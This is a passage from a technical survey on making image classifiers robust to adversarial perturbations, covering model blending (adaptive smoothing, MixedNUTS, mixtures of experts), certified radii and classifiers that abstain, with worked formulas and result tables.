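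The formula grew out of an earlier method for two-label problems, which corrected an ordinary classifier with a nearest-neighbour classifier, one that copies the label of the closest training example. Such classifiers reach only about 35% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, so Bai and colleagues replaced them with a robust neural network. They also tried averaging the models' raw scores instead of their probabilities, which did worse in their attack tests. This is unsurprising because K's probabilities never exceed 1, so K can add at most 1 − a to any label, whereas an attacker may be able to push a raw score very high.

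### The margin that the accurate model can't overturn

Let y be the label that C returns at x. Suppose that at every point x′ in the ball, C's probability for y exceeds its probability for every other label by more than (1 − a)/a. The blend then returns y throughout the ball, whatever K does. To see why, compare y with a rival label i at x′:

F_y − F_i = (1 − a)·(K_y − K_i) + a·(C_y − C_i).

The first term is at least −(1 − a), with equality when K gives i probability 1. The second term is greater than a·(1 − a)/a, which is 1 − a. The sum is therefore positive, so y scores higher than i. Bai and colleagues state the result with "at least" instead of "more than", which allows a tie when the two sides are equal.

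| Mixing weight a | Most that K can add to a rival | Margin that C needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

When C's weight a is 0.5, the guarantee requires C to give its predicted class probability 1 everywhere in the ball, which a network with ordinary output probabilities never does. With a smaller weight, no margin is large enough. Suppose C gives "ship" 0.6 and "truck" 0.3, a margin of 0.3, and an attacker has made K give "truck" probability 1. At a = 2/3, the blend gives "ship" 0.40 and "truck" 0.53, so it predicts "truck". At a = 0.8, it gives them 0.48 and 0.44, so it predicts "ship".

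The condition can't be weakened without knowing something about K. If C's margin drops below (1 − a)/a at some point in the ball, some possible K would change the label there, though the actual K might not.

A blend needs a certificate that C keeps y ahead of every other label by a large enough margin. An ordinary certificate for C only guarantees that y stays ahead, possibly by very little. Interval bounds can certify the margin more easily than they can certify the entropy rule of the ACE architecture. In the earlier example where the entropy rule got no certificate, y still had 69% of the probability in the worst case and each of the other nine labels had about 3%. The margin is therefore 0.66, which is enough for a blend at a = 2/3 or 0.8.

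### Why a blend is still a selector

In its certified experiments, *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) has the accurate model put all its probability on its predicted label. This loses no certificates, because the proof already allows for the accurate model being certain of the wrong label. It also raises natural accuracy by giving the accurate model more influence on the blended output.

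If K and C agree on the label, the blend returns it. If C says "ship" and K says "truck", the blend returns "ship" when

C_ship − C_truck > (1 − a)/a,

and "truck" when the difference is smaller. So the blend does choose between the two models, and it chooses by how strongly C prefers its own label to K's. Raising a lowers the bar for C. A weighted vote between one accurate and one certified model couldn't do this, because every vote has the same strength however sure the model is.

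Hard selection needs one certificate for the selector and another for C's label, while a blend needs only a certificate for C's margin, which replaces both. The ceiling on certified accuracy from the second section still applies, because every certificate protects C's label.

### The certified radius

For a C whose output probabilities have a known Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by d narrows the gap between two labels by at most 2Ld. Bai and colleagues get the blend's radius by asking how far the input can move before the gap falls to (1 − a)/a:

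R = (C_y − C_i − (1 − a)/a) / (2L),

where i is C's runner-up. (Their version lets each label have its own constant.) This is C's own radius minus a fixed amount, (1 − a)/(2aL). The repaired cascade of the third section has the same form, r(x) − t, with this amount as the threshold t. A blend with a Lipschitz-bounded C therefore certifies exactly what a cascade with that threshold certifies.

For a smoothed C, let p₁ and p₂ be the smoothed probabilities of the winning label and the runner-up. The formula from Bai and colleagues is

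R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(a·p₁) − Φ⁻¹(a·p₂ + 1 − a)).

At a = 1, the certified radius is the usual smoothing radius. The proof rescales the base classifier's outputs so that the top class gets a·p₁ and the runner-up gets a·p₂ + 1 − a, which is the runner-up's blended score when K gives it the maximum score of 1. The proof then applies the usual smoothing bound to the rescaled outputs.

That last step gives away a lot of radius. The usual bound allows for any outputs between 0 and 1, but the winner's rescaled outputs never exceed a. A direct derivation, which is not in their papers, avoids the loss. By the smoothing proof in the first section, the winner's probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ) when the input moves by d. If all rivals together have the rest, C's margin is large enough as long as the winner's probability is above 1/(2a). The blend's radius is therefore

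R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2a))).

This again has the form of the repaired cascade, with t = σΦ⁻¹(1/(2a)). The table compares the formulas for σ = 0.5, with all rivals combined.

| Winning label's probability | C alone | a = 0.8, published formula | a = 0.8, direct | a = 2/3, published formula | a = 2/3, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 1.16 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.83 |

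Unlike the direct formula, the published formula can never give more than σΦ⁻¹(a), which is 0.42 at a = 0.8, even if every noisy copy gets the same label.

### The reported curves

Bai and colleagues plotted certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the Euclidean radius. K was a standard network with 97.25% natural accuracy, and C was a smoothed network. They compared the blend with a second smoothed network that used less noise, and chose the value of a that gave both the same natural accuracy.

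The blend's certified accuracy drops abruptly once the radius rises above zero. Its natural accuracy includes images that the accurate model K gets right and the certified model C gets wrong, and none of these can be certified at any positive radius. If the blend labels 80% of images correctly and 15 percentage points of that come from K overruling C, certified accuracy is at most 65% at any radius above zero. Hard selection has the same drop for the same reason.

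Beyond the jump, which model certified more images depended on the formula. When Bai and colleagues used only C's Lipschitz constant of 0.80/σ, the curves crossed, with the baseline certifying more images at small radii and the blend certifying more at large ones. The adaptive smoothing paper repeats the test with a more accurate K (98.50%) and finds that adjusting a and σ together moves the crossing point without changing natural accuracy. With the tighter smoothing formula, both models' radii grew, but the baseline's grew more, and it certified more images than the blend.

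Bai and colleagues infer that smoothed models often stay right with low confidence far from the original image, so they suit blending less well than Lipschitz models do. There is something to this, since a smoothed model's vote is close to even at the edge of its certified radius. But the loose formula probably accounts for much of the result. Suppose the blend has a = 0.8 and noise σ, the baseline has half as much noise, and all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label. The largest radius each model can certify is then:

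| Formula | Baseline, noise σ/2 | Blend, noise σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 0.31σ | 0.47σ |
| Published smoothing formula | 1.6σ | 0.84σ |
| Direct smoothing formula | 1.6σ | 2.9σ |

The blend reaches larger radii than the baseline in the first and third rows. It does worse only with the published smoothing formula. Redrawing the curves with the direct formula would show how many images the blend gains at large radii. The curves also use plain averages over 10,000 noisy copies, without confidence bounds.

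### What attacks found at a fixed weight

Most experiments on blending involve no certificates. They replace C with a network trained to resist attacks, called the robust model below, and measure how many images are still classified correctly under attack.

Bai and colleagues blended two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The standard network had 95.28% natural accuracy and 0.10% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, while the robust network had 83.53% and 44.17%. As the mixing weight passed 0.5, the blend's accuracy under attack rose quickly from near zero to more than 30%, while its natural accuracy fell slowly. The threshold at 0.5 follows from the margin proof, but the size of the rise depends on how confident the robust model is.

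The robust model's average confidence margin was 0.768 (median 0.933) on attacked images that it still labelled correctly, so K could rarely overturn those labels. Its average margin was only 0.434 on unmodified images that it labelled wrongly, so K could often correct the mistake. K's average margin was 0.982 on unmodified images that it labelled correctly.

Blending also compared well with training a single network to balance natural accuracy and robustness. The training method TRADES has a setting that trades one for the other, and a blend of the networks trained at its two extremes beat the networks trained at settings in between. The blend roughly matched IAAT, another single-network method, which reached 89.19% natural accuracy and 53.73% accuracy under attack. The true accuracies under attack may be lower, and the margins may be smaller.

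### Letting a network set the weight for each input

No fixed weight suits every image. K is better on unmodified images, and the robust model is better on images altered to fool K. However, images altered to fool the robust model often don't fool K. When Bai and colleagues attacked blends with different fixed weights, the robust model did better on the altered images at weights up to 0.9967, and K did better at higher weights.

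Adaptive smoothing therefore replaces the constant a with a mixing network that outputs a weight a(x) for each image. Bai and colleagues prove that some weighting function would make the blend right whenever either model is right. The proof builds that function from the true labels, like the ideal routing rule in the first section, so it doesn't show how to find one when the labels are unknown.

The mixing network is a modified ResNet-18 that reads internal features from both models. Both models stay frozen while it trains on unmodified and attacked images. The training attacks vary in radius and number of steps, and they include a term that aims to lower the weight and so shift the blend toward K. The design comes from an earlier network for detecting adversarial examples, which Carlini and Wagner had broken by attacking the classifier and the detector together.

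A certificate for the adaptive blend needs a lower bound on the weight. If a(x′) is at least a_min everywhere in the ball, a margin above (1 − a_min)/a_min is enough, because a larger weight only lowers the requirement. Bai and colleagues suggest building this minimum into the mixing network, so that its output can't go below a_min. The certificates then hold however an attacker manipulates the network, but they are the same ones that a fixed weight of a_min would give. The network also can't give K more weight than that fixed blend does, so it can only help on images where C is right and K is wrong.

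Better certificates would need a separate bound for each image. Suppose the mixing network outputs 0.95 at x and its output changes by at most 0.3 per unit of distance. Within a distance of 0.5, the weight on C is at least 0.8, so C needs a margin of 0.25 there. But the mixing network reads K's internal features, so bounding its output over a ball would mean bounding part of K too, which these designs are meant to avoid.

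The reported results for adaptive smoothing come from attacks. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in a hundred classes, at a radius of 8/255. The robust model alone has 69.17% natural accuracy and 36.98% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. The white-box attackers have the mixing network's gradients, which show how to change the image to move the weight, while the grey-box attacker does not. The last column adds a search aimed at lowering the weight to the white-box attack.

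| Attack used in training the mixing network | Natural | Grey-box PGD | White-box PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack aimed at the weight too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-box PGD | 83.99 | 40.04 | 30.59 | 23.54 | 23.78 |
| White-box PGD | 83.96 | 39.80 | 34.48 | 26.37 | 26.17 |
| White-box AutoAttack | 80.90 | 39.26 | 38.92 | 32.94 | 32.80 |

The mixing network is most robust to the kind of attack it trained on. In the first row, AutoAttack causes errors on more than 40% of the images that were still classified correctly under the grey-box attack. Training on stronger attacks recovers most of this loss but lowers natural accuracy by about three points. The extra search against the weight changes little. In the first row accuracy rises, which a strictly stronger attack couldn't cause, so differences that small are probably noise. This is reassuring about the attacks that Bai and colleagues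 tried, but the first row shows how much a new kind of attack can change the result.

### MixedNUTS

A blend works better if the robust model is very sure when it is right and very unsure when it is wrong. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, sharpen that contrast without training any network. K reports only its label, and the robust model's raw scores go through four steps:

1. Shift and rescale each image's scores so that their mean is 0 and their variance is 1.
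2. Add a constant c and apply a smooth function that pushes low values towards zero.
3. Raise the results to a power p and keep their signs, which shrinks small values and enlarges large ones.
4. Multiply by a constant s and convert to probabilities.

The transformation almost never changes the robust model's label. It mainly lowers the margins when two labels are close and raises them when one label leads clearly. A search over 512 combinations of the three constants then picks the one that leaves the fewest wrong answers on unmodified images with a margin large enough to overrule K, while keeping such a margin for about 98.5% of the right answers on attacked images. The search uses saved scores and takes under ten seconds on a laptop, but the attack on 1,000 images that precedes it takes one to three hours on a graphics card.

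The robust model gets a mixing weight of 0.999 on CIFAR-10, 0.986 on CIFAR-100 and 0.997 on ImageNet. The accurate model can still decide many answers despite its small weight, because the transformation pushes many of the robust model's uncertain answers below the margin needed to overrule the accurate model, which is only 0.001 to 0.014 at these weights.

Which model determines the blend's label depends on the robust model's lead over K's label. Bai and colleagues use its lead over the runner-up instead, which is not quite exact. If the robust model gives "ship" 0.45, "truck" 0.40 and "plane" 0.10, and K predicts "plane", the blend at a = 0.8 returns "ship" even though its lead over "truck" is only 0.05. Because of such cases, K corrects slightly fewer mistakes than their argument assumes.

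The table gives the 2023 results for adaptive smoothing and the 2024 results for MixedNUTS, in percent, at maximum-change radii. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, which Bai and colleagues adapted to the blend for MixedNUTS.

| Dataset | Model | Natural | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accurate model | 98.50 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust model in adaptive smoothing | 93.25 | 70.69 |
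| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23 | 68.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust model in MixedNUTS | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 69.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Accurate model | 91.38 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust model in both | 75.22 | 42.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21 | 38.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08 | 41.80 |
| ImageNet | Accurate model | 86.18 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | Robust model in MixedNUTS | 78.92 | 59.56 |
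| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48 | 58.50 |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains almost eight points of natural accuracy over the robust model alone and loses less than one point under attack. Choosing between the same two models at random, with the odds set to give the same natural accuracy, would leave about 22% accuracy under attack. MixedNUTS must run both networks on every image, which on CIFAR-10 adds about 25% to the robust model's computation.

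Attacking this system takes care, because K's bare label gives an attacker no gradient to follow and the second step flattens many of the robust model's gradients. Bai and colleagues guided their attack with a smoother stand-in for the blend. When the attack followed only the transformed scores, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.97%, compared with 41.80% using the full stand-in, and the suite's one gradient-free attack broke 12 images that the others had missed. With the full stand-in, it broke no further images. This suggests that the gradient attacks were working, but it doesn't guarantee that stronger attacks would fail. The certified results carry over to MixedNUTS in principle, but a certificate would have to cover the robust model's margin after the transformation.

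RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. When Bai and colleagues submitted their work, MixedNUTS ranked second on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and third on CIFAR-10. Adaptive smoothing had ranked second on CIFAR-100 and third on CIFAR-10 when it was submitted a year earlier. Newer entries may have overtaken both.

### Blending two mixtures of experts

The same average can combine two models that each contain a router. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, blend a standard mixture of experts for images with a robust one. They give the robust model a weight of at least 0.5, the same minimum as in the margin proof, and derive certified bounds for both a single mixture of experts and the blend.

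If both parts output probabilities, the margin proof applies directly, and the robust part needs a margin above (1 − a)/a throughout the ball. Proving that margin is harder than for an ordinary network because the router's weights change with the image as well. The following is a direct derivation, not a statement of their theorem. Suppose each expert's probabilities have Lipschitz constant L_f and the weight of expert i has constant L_i. The combined probabilities then have a constant of at most

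L = L_f + ½·(L_1 + L_2 + …).

The factor of one half appears because the weights add up to 1, so any weight one expert gains, the others lose. With four experts, L_f = 0.5 and each L_i = 0.1, L is 0.7. If the robust part has a margin of 0.8 and a is 0.8, the blend's certified radius is 0.39. Leaving the router's terms out of L would give a radius of 0.55, but that radius would not be proved.

This works only if the weights change gradually. If the router uses only the top expert, an expert's weight can jump from 0 to 1, so no finite constant exists. A certificate then needs one of the proofs about routing from the second section.

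Zhang and colleagues also attacked the router and the experts separately, using a mixture of four ResNet-18 experts with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Each attack aims at one part, but the altered image then goes to the whole model:

| Attack at radius 8/255 | Aimed at the whole model | Aimed at the experts | Aimed at the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps | 52.54 | 3.11 | 54.67 |
| AutoAttack | 14.25 | 2.95 | 55.2 |

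They conclude that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router, but the first column looks wrong. Every altered image goes through the same complete model, so an attack on the whole model must do at least as well as an attack on the experts unless its search fails. The model's accuracy under attack is therefore at most 2.95%, not 14.25% or 52.54%.

The router figures are also hard to interpret because they measure how often the final label stays correct, and a router could send many images to a different expert that gives the same answer. Zhang and colleagues' training runs suggest that altering images does change the routing. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy dropped suddenly between epochs 80 and 90, which they attribute to the router sending altered images to less robust experts. Their remedy also trains the expert with the second-highest weight to give similar outputs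 on altered and unmodified images. Accuracy under PGD rose from 53.74% to 69.09%, while natural accuracy fell from 79.08% to 77.81%.

That gain needs a stronger test. The robust model in MixedNUTS has 267 million parameters and keeps 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius, so it would be surprising if experts as small as ResNet-18 came so close to that figure. In the table above, PGD aimed at the whole model overstated robustness by about 50 points.

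## What changes if the system may decline to answer?

A hard-selection composite can drop the accurate model K and abstain whenever the selector S doesn't pick the certified model C. If C provably returns the correct label throughout the perturbation ball, the system never returns a wrong label there, because it returns either C's label or none. This guarantee requires no proof about S. An attacker may still be able to make S reject C, but the system then abstains instead of returning K's unproven label.

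This guarantee, that the system returns the correct label or abstains everywhere in the ball, is weaker than the certificates in earlier sections. A system that always abstains meets it on every image, so a correct-or-abstain rate means little on its own. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) uses two error rates. Natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that the system labels wrongly or declines. Adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker can alter so that the system returns a wrong label. Abstaining counts only toward natural error, so a system that always abstains has 100% natural error and 0% adversarial error.

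### The same 1,000 images with and without a fallback model

In the second section's example, S sent 500 of 1,000 images to C and 500 to K. C had correct certificates for 600 images, and S provably picked C throughout the ball on 400 of those. The table shows what happens if the system declines to answer on the 500 images that went to K.

| Images out of 1,000 | Fallback is K | Fallback is no answer |
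|---|---|---|
| Unmodified image gets the right label | 930 | 470 |
| Unmodified image gets a wrong label | 70 | 30 |
| Unmodified image gets no label | 0 | 500 |
| Provably the right label throughout the ball | 400 | 400 |
| Provably the right label or none throughout the ball | 400 | at least 600 |

The last row gains 200 images because C's certificates now count even where S declines the image (140) or might switch inside the ball (60). The total is marked "at least" because images where S provably abstains throughout the ball also qualify, whatever C would have returned.

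Which system is better depends on how bad a missing answer is compared with a wrong one. Suppose a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and a missing label a penalty of c. Per 1,000 unmodified images, the composite with K has a total penalty of 70 and the abstaining one 30 + 500c, so abstaining is better only if c is below 0.08. If attackers succeed wherever no proof rules it out, the totals per 1,000 altered images are 600 for the composite with K and at most 400 + 200c for the abstaining one. With c at 0.2, abstaining becomes better once attackers alter more than about 27% of the inputs. That share is implausibly high for a photo-sorting service, but may be plausible for a filter that people actively try to evade.

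### What "abstaining" can mean

Researchers use "abstain" for three different mechanisms. A network can have an extra output, trained like a class, that stands for "no answer". A system can run a certifier on each input and refuse to answer when the certifier cannot certify that input. The sampling procedure in randomized smoothing abstains when the vote is too close, which is why ACES sometimes returns no label.

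The smoothed classifier has a definite label at almost every input, and the smoothing procedure abstains when it hasn't drawn enough noisy copies to find that label. If the true winner gets 52% of the votes and the permitted error is 0.1%, the procedure settles on a label only about 3% of the time with 1,000 copies, but almost always with 100,000. A designer can therefore reduce these abstentions by using more computing time. This doesn't work for the other two mechanisms, where the refusal is part of the function that the system computes.

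### Refusing without a certificate

Any model with a sound certifier can refuse in this way without new training. The designer picks a radius ε, and the system returns C's label if the certifier succeeds at ε and refuses otherwise. Suppose C labels an unmodified image x correctly, and an attacker finds an x′ within ε of x that C labels wrongly. A certificate at x′ would guarantee that C gives x the same label, which it doesn't, so the certifier fails at x′ and the system refuses it. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes its method as certain to detect every adversarial example, though it may also flag some unmodified inputs.

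Cascades use the same test but pass the refused input to another model. A system with one model that can decline to answer has no second label to conflict with the first.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) built the refusal into the network itself in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. Their network computes an extra score from its ordinary scores and its Lipschitz constants. In a simple version for the Euclidean norm, with the constant L of the first section, the extra score is

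runner-up's score + √2·L·ε,

which is as close as the runner-up could come if the input moved by ε. If the extra score is the highest, the network refuses. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the addition is 0.71. An image with scores of 3.0 for "ship" and 2.0 for "truck" gets the label "ship", because 2.71 is below 3.0. If "truck" scores 2.5, the extra score is 3.21 and the network refuses. During training, the extra score enters the usual loss as one more class, so the network learns to keep large margins on images that it should answer.

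Two inputs within ε of each other can then never get different labels, although one or both may be refused. This holds for all inputs, not only those in a test set, hence the word "globally". The label may still be wrong, and the system may answer x but refuse other inputs in the ε-ball around it. By the formula for the repaired cascade, guaranteeing an answer throughout the ball takes a certified radius of 2ε at x, twice what the network needs to answer x itself.

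### Training a network to abstain

A network with a trained abstain class learns which inputs to decline, instead of declining every input for which a certifier's proof fails. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter added one such class to a network in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection* (2021) and trained the whole network with interval bounds. They wanted a proof because adaptive attacks had broken most earlier detectors of adversarial examples.

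Let z_y be the score of the correct label, z_a the abstain score and z_k the score of a wrong label k. The network passes verification at an image if, for every wrong label k,

max(z_y, z_a) ≥ z_k at every point of the ball.

The correct label may lead in one part of the ball and the abstain class in another. A verifier that tries to prove that one of them leads throughout the ball will miss such cases. A verifier can instead look for a weight η between 0 and 1 such that η·z_y + (1 − η)·z_a is at least z_k throughout the ball. This is enough because the larger of z_y and z_a is never below their weighted average.

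For example, let e be an unknown between −1 and 1, and suppose z_y − z_k = 1 + 3e and z_a − z_k = 1 − 3e. Each difference falls to −2 somewhere in the ball, but with η = ½ their average is always 1. Interval bounds can use this cancellation because a network's last layer is linear, which lets the verifier combine the scores before taking the worst case over the previous layer. With one abstain class, Sheikholeslami and colleagues find the best η exactly by sorting and comparing a finite list of values.

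The training loss has three parts:

loss = L_robust + λ₁·L_abstain + λ₂·L_natural.

L_robust is the worst-case loss in the ball for the correct label, as in ordinary certified training. L_abstain is the worst-case value in the ball of the smaller of two losses, one for the correct label and one for the abstain class, so it is low if the network declines altered images. L_natural is the ordinary loss on unmodified images with their correct labels, and it penalises the network for declining them. In the follow-up paper *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) write that a larger λ₂ makes networks more robust and less accurate on unmodified images. The formula suggests the reverse, so anyone reusing their settings should check the effect of each weight.

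When Baharlouei and colleagues measure accuracy on unmodified images, they count an abstention as an error. When they verify robustness, they allow the network to abstain anywhere in the ball around an image, including on the unmodified image itself.

### Several abstain classes

One abstain class may not be enough, because altered images can lie on several sides of the unmodified ones. Baharlouei and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which real data cluster around 0 and adversarial data around −10 and 10, with twice as many adversarial points as real ones. A detector with one linear abstain score can split the line at only one point, so it gets at least a third of the points wrong. With two abstain classes it can split the line at −5 and 5, which lowers the error to about 0.45%. Baharlouei and colleagues state only that the error is below 10%.

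A network with several abstain classes is equivalent to one with a single abstain class and an extra layer that takes the maximum, but interval bounds get looser with every layer. In a test with 400 points, the abstain classes of a two-layer network accounted for 14 verified points, and 13 points failed verification. In the equivalent three-layer network, the abstain class accounted for 8 verified points, and 21 failed. Baharlouei and colleagues therefore keep the classes separate and give each one its own weight in the average. They optimise these weights step by step because the sorting method handles only one abstain class.

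Adding abstain classes doesn't always help. In the example on a line, training can settle on two cuts that both lie near 5, so that one of the classes does nothing. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy and found it in real networks too. On CIFAR-10, a small network improved as they went from one abstain class to four, then declined, and was worse with ten than with one. To prevent this, they add a penalty when a class's average weight over a batch of images falls below a set minimum. With the penalty, results stayed nearly the same from four classes to twenty, so a designer no longer has to search for the right number.

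The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for larger networks, converted from error rates into percentages of the test set. "Verified" means that an ordinary network gives the right label throughout the ball, or that a network that can abstain gives either the right label or an abstention throughout it.

| Radius | Network | Natural accuracy | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Ordinary, IBP training | 49.49 | 31.56 |
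| 8/255 | Ordinary, IBP-CROWN training | 45.98 | 33.06 |
| 8/255 | One abstain class | 44.40 | 36.37 |
| 8/255 | Several abstain classes | 43.28 | 38.55 |
| 8/255 | The same, with a slower verifier | 43.28 | 42.45 |
| 16/255 | Ordinary, IBP training | 31.03 | 21.88 |
| 16/255 | Ordinary, IBP-CROWN training | 33.94 | 23.20 |
| 16/255 | One abstain class | 33.63 | 32.08 |
| 16/255 | Several abstain classes | 33.75 | 35.43 |
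| 16/255 | The same, with a slower verifier | 33.75 | 37.19 |

IBP-CROWN is a training method that adds tighter linear bounds to interval propagation. The slower verifier, β-CROWN, splits the problem into cases according to whether each uncertain ReLU unit is on or off. The table has no β-CROWN result for the network with one abstain class, so the fair comparison uses the interval figures, where the extra classes add 2.2 points at 8/255 and 3.4 points at 16/255.

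The 42.45% also conflicts with another result by Baharlouei and colleagues. They attacked a multiple-abstain network with PGD at 8/255 and succeeded on 60.29% of images, so the network can be robust on at most 39.71%. The two networks have almost the same natural error (56.44% and 56.72%), but they can't be the same network if both results are right. The 38.55% from interval bounds is safer to use because it is below the 39.71% limit.

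### What abstention costs, and the factor of two

The simplest abstaining rule takes a classifier that always answers and declines every input within distance t of its decision boundary. An input's signed margin is its distance to that boundary, made negative if the classifier labels the input incorrectly. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that the rule's natural error equals the share of inputs with a signed margin below t, and that its adversarial error at radius ε is at most the share with a signed margin below ε − t.

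For a worked example, suppose there are two equally common labels whose measurements follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and 1. The boundary is at 0 and the attacker can shift a measurement by ε = 0.5. The percentages are:

| t | Unmodified, wrong label | Unmodified, declined | Natural error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9 | 0 | 15.9 | 30.9 |
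| 0.25 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 15.9 |

Each step down the table raises natural error and lowers adversarial error. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that this happens whenever the region in which the classifier abstains grows and the decision boundary stays fixed. The result holds for any two-label classifier, any data distribution and any shape of region. The errors change because the classifier now abstains on some unmodified inputs that it used to label correctly and some altered inputs that it used to label wrongly.

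Al Makdah and colleagues conclude that abstention can improve robustness only by worsening nominal performance. That holds for a fixed boundary, but the theorem doesn't rule out moving the boundary and the abstention region together. Laidlaw and Feizi did this by training the classifier and its abstentions jointly. They report that both kinds of error are lower than with the distance rule, though they tested robustness only against attacks. The trade-off also arises partly because declined inputs are counted as errors. In the example, wrong labels on unmodified inputs fall from 15.9% to 6.7%, so the whole rise in natural error comes from declined inputs.

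In the middle row, t is half of ε and both errors are 22.7%. A classifier that always answers has the same error against an attacker who can shift the measurement by 0.25. This is an example of a general link between abstaining at radius ε and always answering at radius ε/2.

One direction follows from a midpoint argument. Suppose a classifier gives the right label everywhere within ε/2 of x, and a system uses that classifier but refuses any input that has a differently labeled point within ε/2 of it. The system answers x correctly. For any x′ within ε of x, the midpoint of x and x′ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is close enough to x, and if the system answers x′, it must give the same label. The system therefore either refuses x′ or gives it the right label.

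Tramèr (2021) proved the other direction in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a system answers x correctly and returns only the right label or an abstention within ε of x. A classifier that always answers can then work as follows on any altered input z within ε/2 of x:

1. Search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the system doesn't decline.
2. Return the label that the system gives there.

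The search succeeds because x is one of the inputs it covers. The label is right because every input it covers is within ε of x. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, but it cannot be run on images because the search would have to cover a whole ball in thousands of dimensions.

The result assumes a detector that holds against every attack at radius ε, and it gives a quick check on claims of that kind. Suppose someone claims that a detector is right or abstains at radius 16/255 on 85% of CIFAR-10 images, and also answers those images when they are unmodified. Then a classifier with 85% robust accuracy at 8/255 must exist, though it may be slow. By comparison, the robust model in MixedNUTS keeps 71.07% accuracy under attack at that radius. Tramèr applied the argument to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust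 than any known. Since years of direct work had not produced such a classifier, it is much more likely that the attacks used to test those detectors were too weak. The argument doesn't prove this, because slow classifiers might reach a robustness that fast ones can't.

The certified results for abstain classes pass this check easily, but the midpoint argument makes them look less impressive. The ordinary IBP-CROWN network is provably correct throughout an 8/255 ball on 33.06% of images. If it abstains on every input it can't certify at 8/255, it answers those 33.06% correctly, and under perturbations of up to 16/255 it either still answers them correctly or abstains. The network with one trained abstain class does about the same, with 33.63% natural accuracy and 32.08% verified at 16/255. Networks with several abstain classes do slightly better, with 33.75% and 35.43%. The ordinary networks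 look 9 to 14 points worse at 16/255 in the table largely because they have to answer every time. This comparison follows directly from the published figures, but Baharlouei and colleagues did not run it as an experiment.

### When abstention makes the difference

Doubling the radius is a modest gain, but under other assumptions a defense succeeds only if it can abstain. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who changes a network's features, the values in its next-to-last layer. The attacker can move an image's feature vector any distance, but only along a random direction.

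This attacker can defeat any classifier that always answers, however well separated the classes are. In a ball around the origin that is enormous compared with the spread of the data, some class's region fills at most half the volume. Balcan and colleagues proved that, for nearly all images of at least one such class, a long move in a random direction ends outside the class's region with probability close to one half or more.

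A classifier that can abstain has a simple defence. It returns the label of the nearest training example if that example lies within a distance τ, and "don't know" otherwise. Moving far away now earns the attacker only a refusal. To cause a mistake, the random line has to pass within τ of a training example from another class. If the nearest such example is at distance r, there are m training examples and the feature vector has n values, the chance of this is roughly at most

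m·(τ/r)ⁿ⁻¹.

With 50,000 training examples, 128 features and τ equal to half of r, the chance is below 10⁻³³. The bound weakens if the attacker can move in several random directions at once. A smaller τ makes mistakes rarer, but the classifier then declines more unmodified images whose features lie far from every training example.

This doesn't contradict Tramèr, whose way of turning a detector into a classifier depends on searching a known set, the ball around the altered input. In the feature-space setting, only the attacker knows the direction, so the classifier has no set to search. Given the line, it could search along it for a point that the detector accepts.

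The random direction is also the main reason for caution, because someone attacking a real network chooses pixel changes that push the features towards a particular target. The theorem therefore gives no certificate for a perturbation ball. But it explains why a rule that must label the whole feature space is fragile when small changes to an image can move its features very far.

### Where abstentions disappear from the figures

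Published verification figures can include images on which the network abstains. At 16/255, the network with several abstain classes has 33.75% natural accuracy, but 37.19% of its images count as verified. An ordinary classifier's verified accuracy cannot exceed its natural accuracy, because the ball around each image includes the unmodified image. So at least 3.4% of the test images count as verified even though the network abstains on the unmodified image. The true share could be much higher, since some of the correctly labelled images may fail verification.

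Changing the denominator has a similar effect. In the example with 1,000 images, the abstaining system answers 500, gets 470 of those right, and provably gives 400 of the 500 the right label throughout the ball. A designer could report 94% accuracy and 80% certified accuracy "on answered inputs", next to 93% and 40% for the composite with K. On all 1,000 images, the abstaining system has 47% and 40%. To make the systems comparable, a designer has to report, as shares of the whole test set, the right, wrong and declined answers on unmodified images and the answers with each of the two guarantees.

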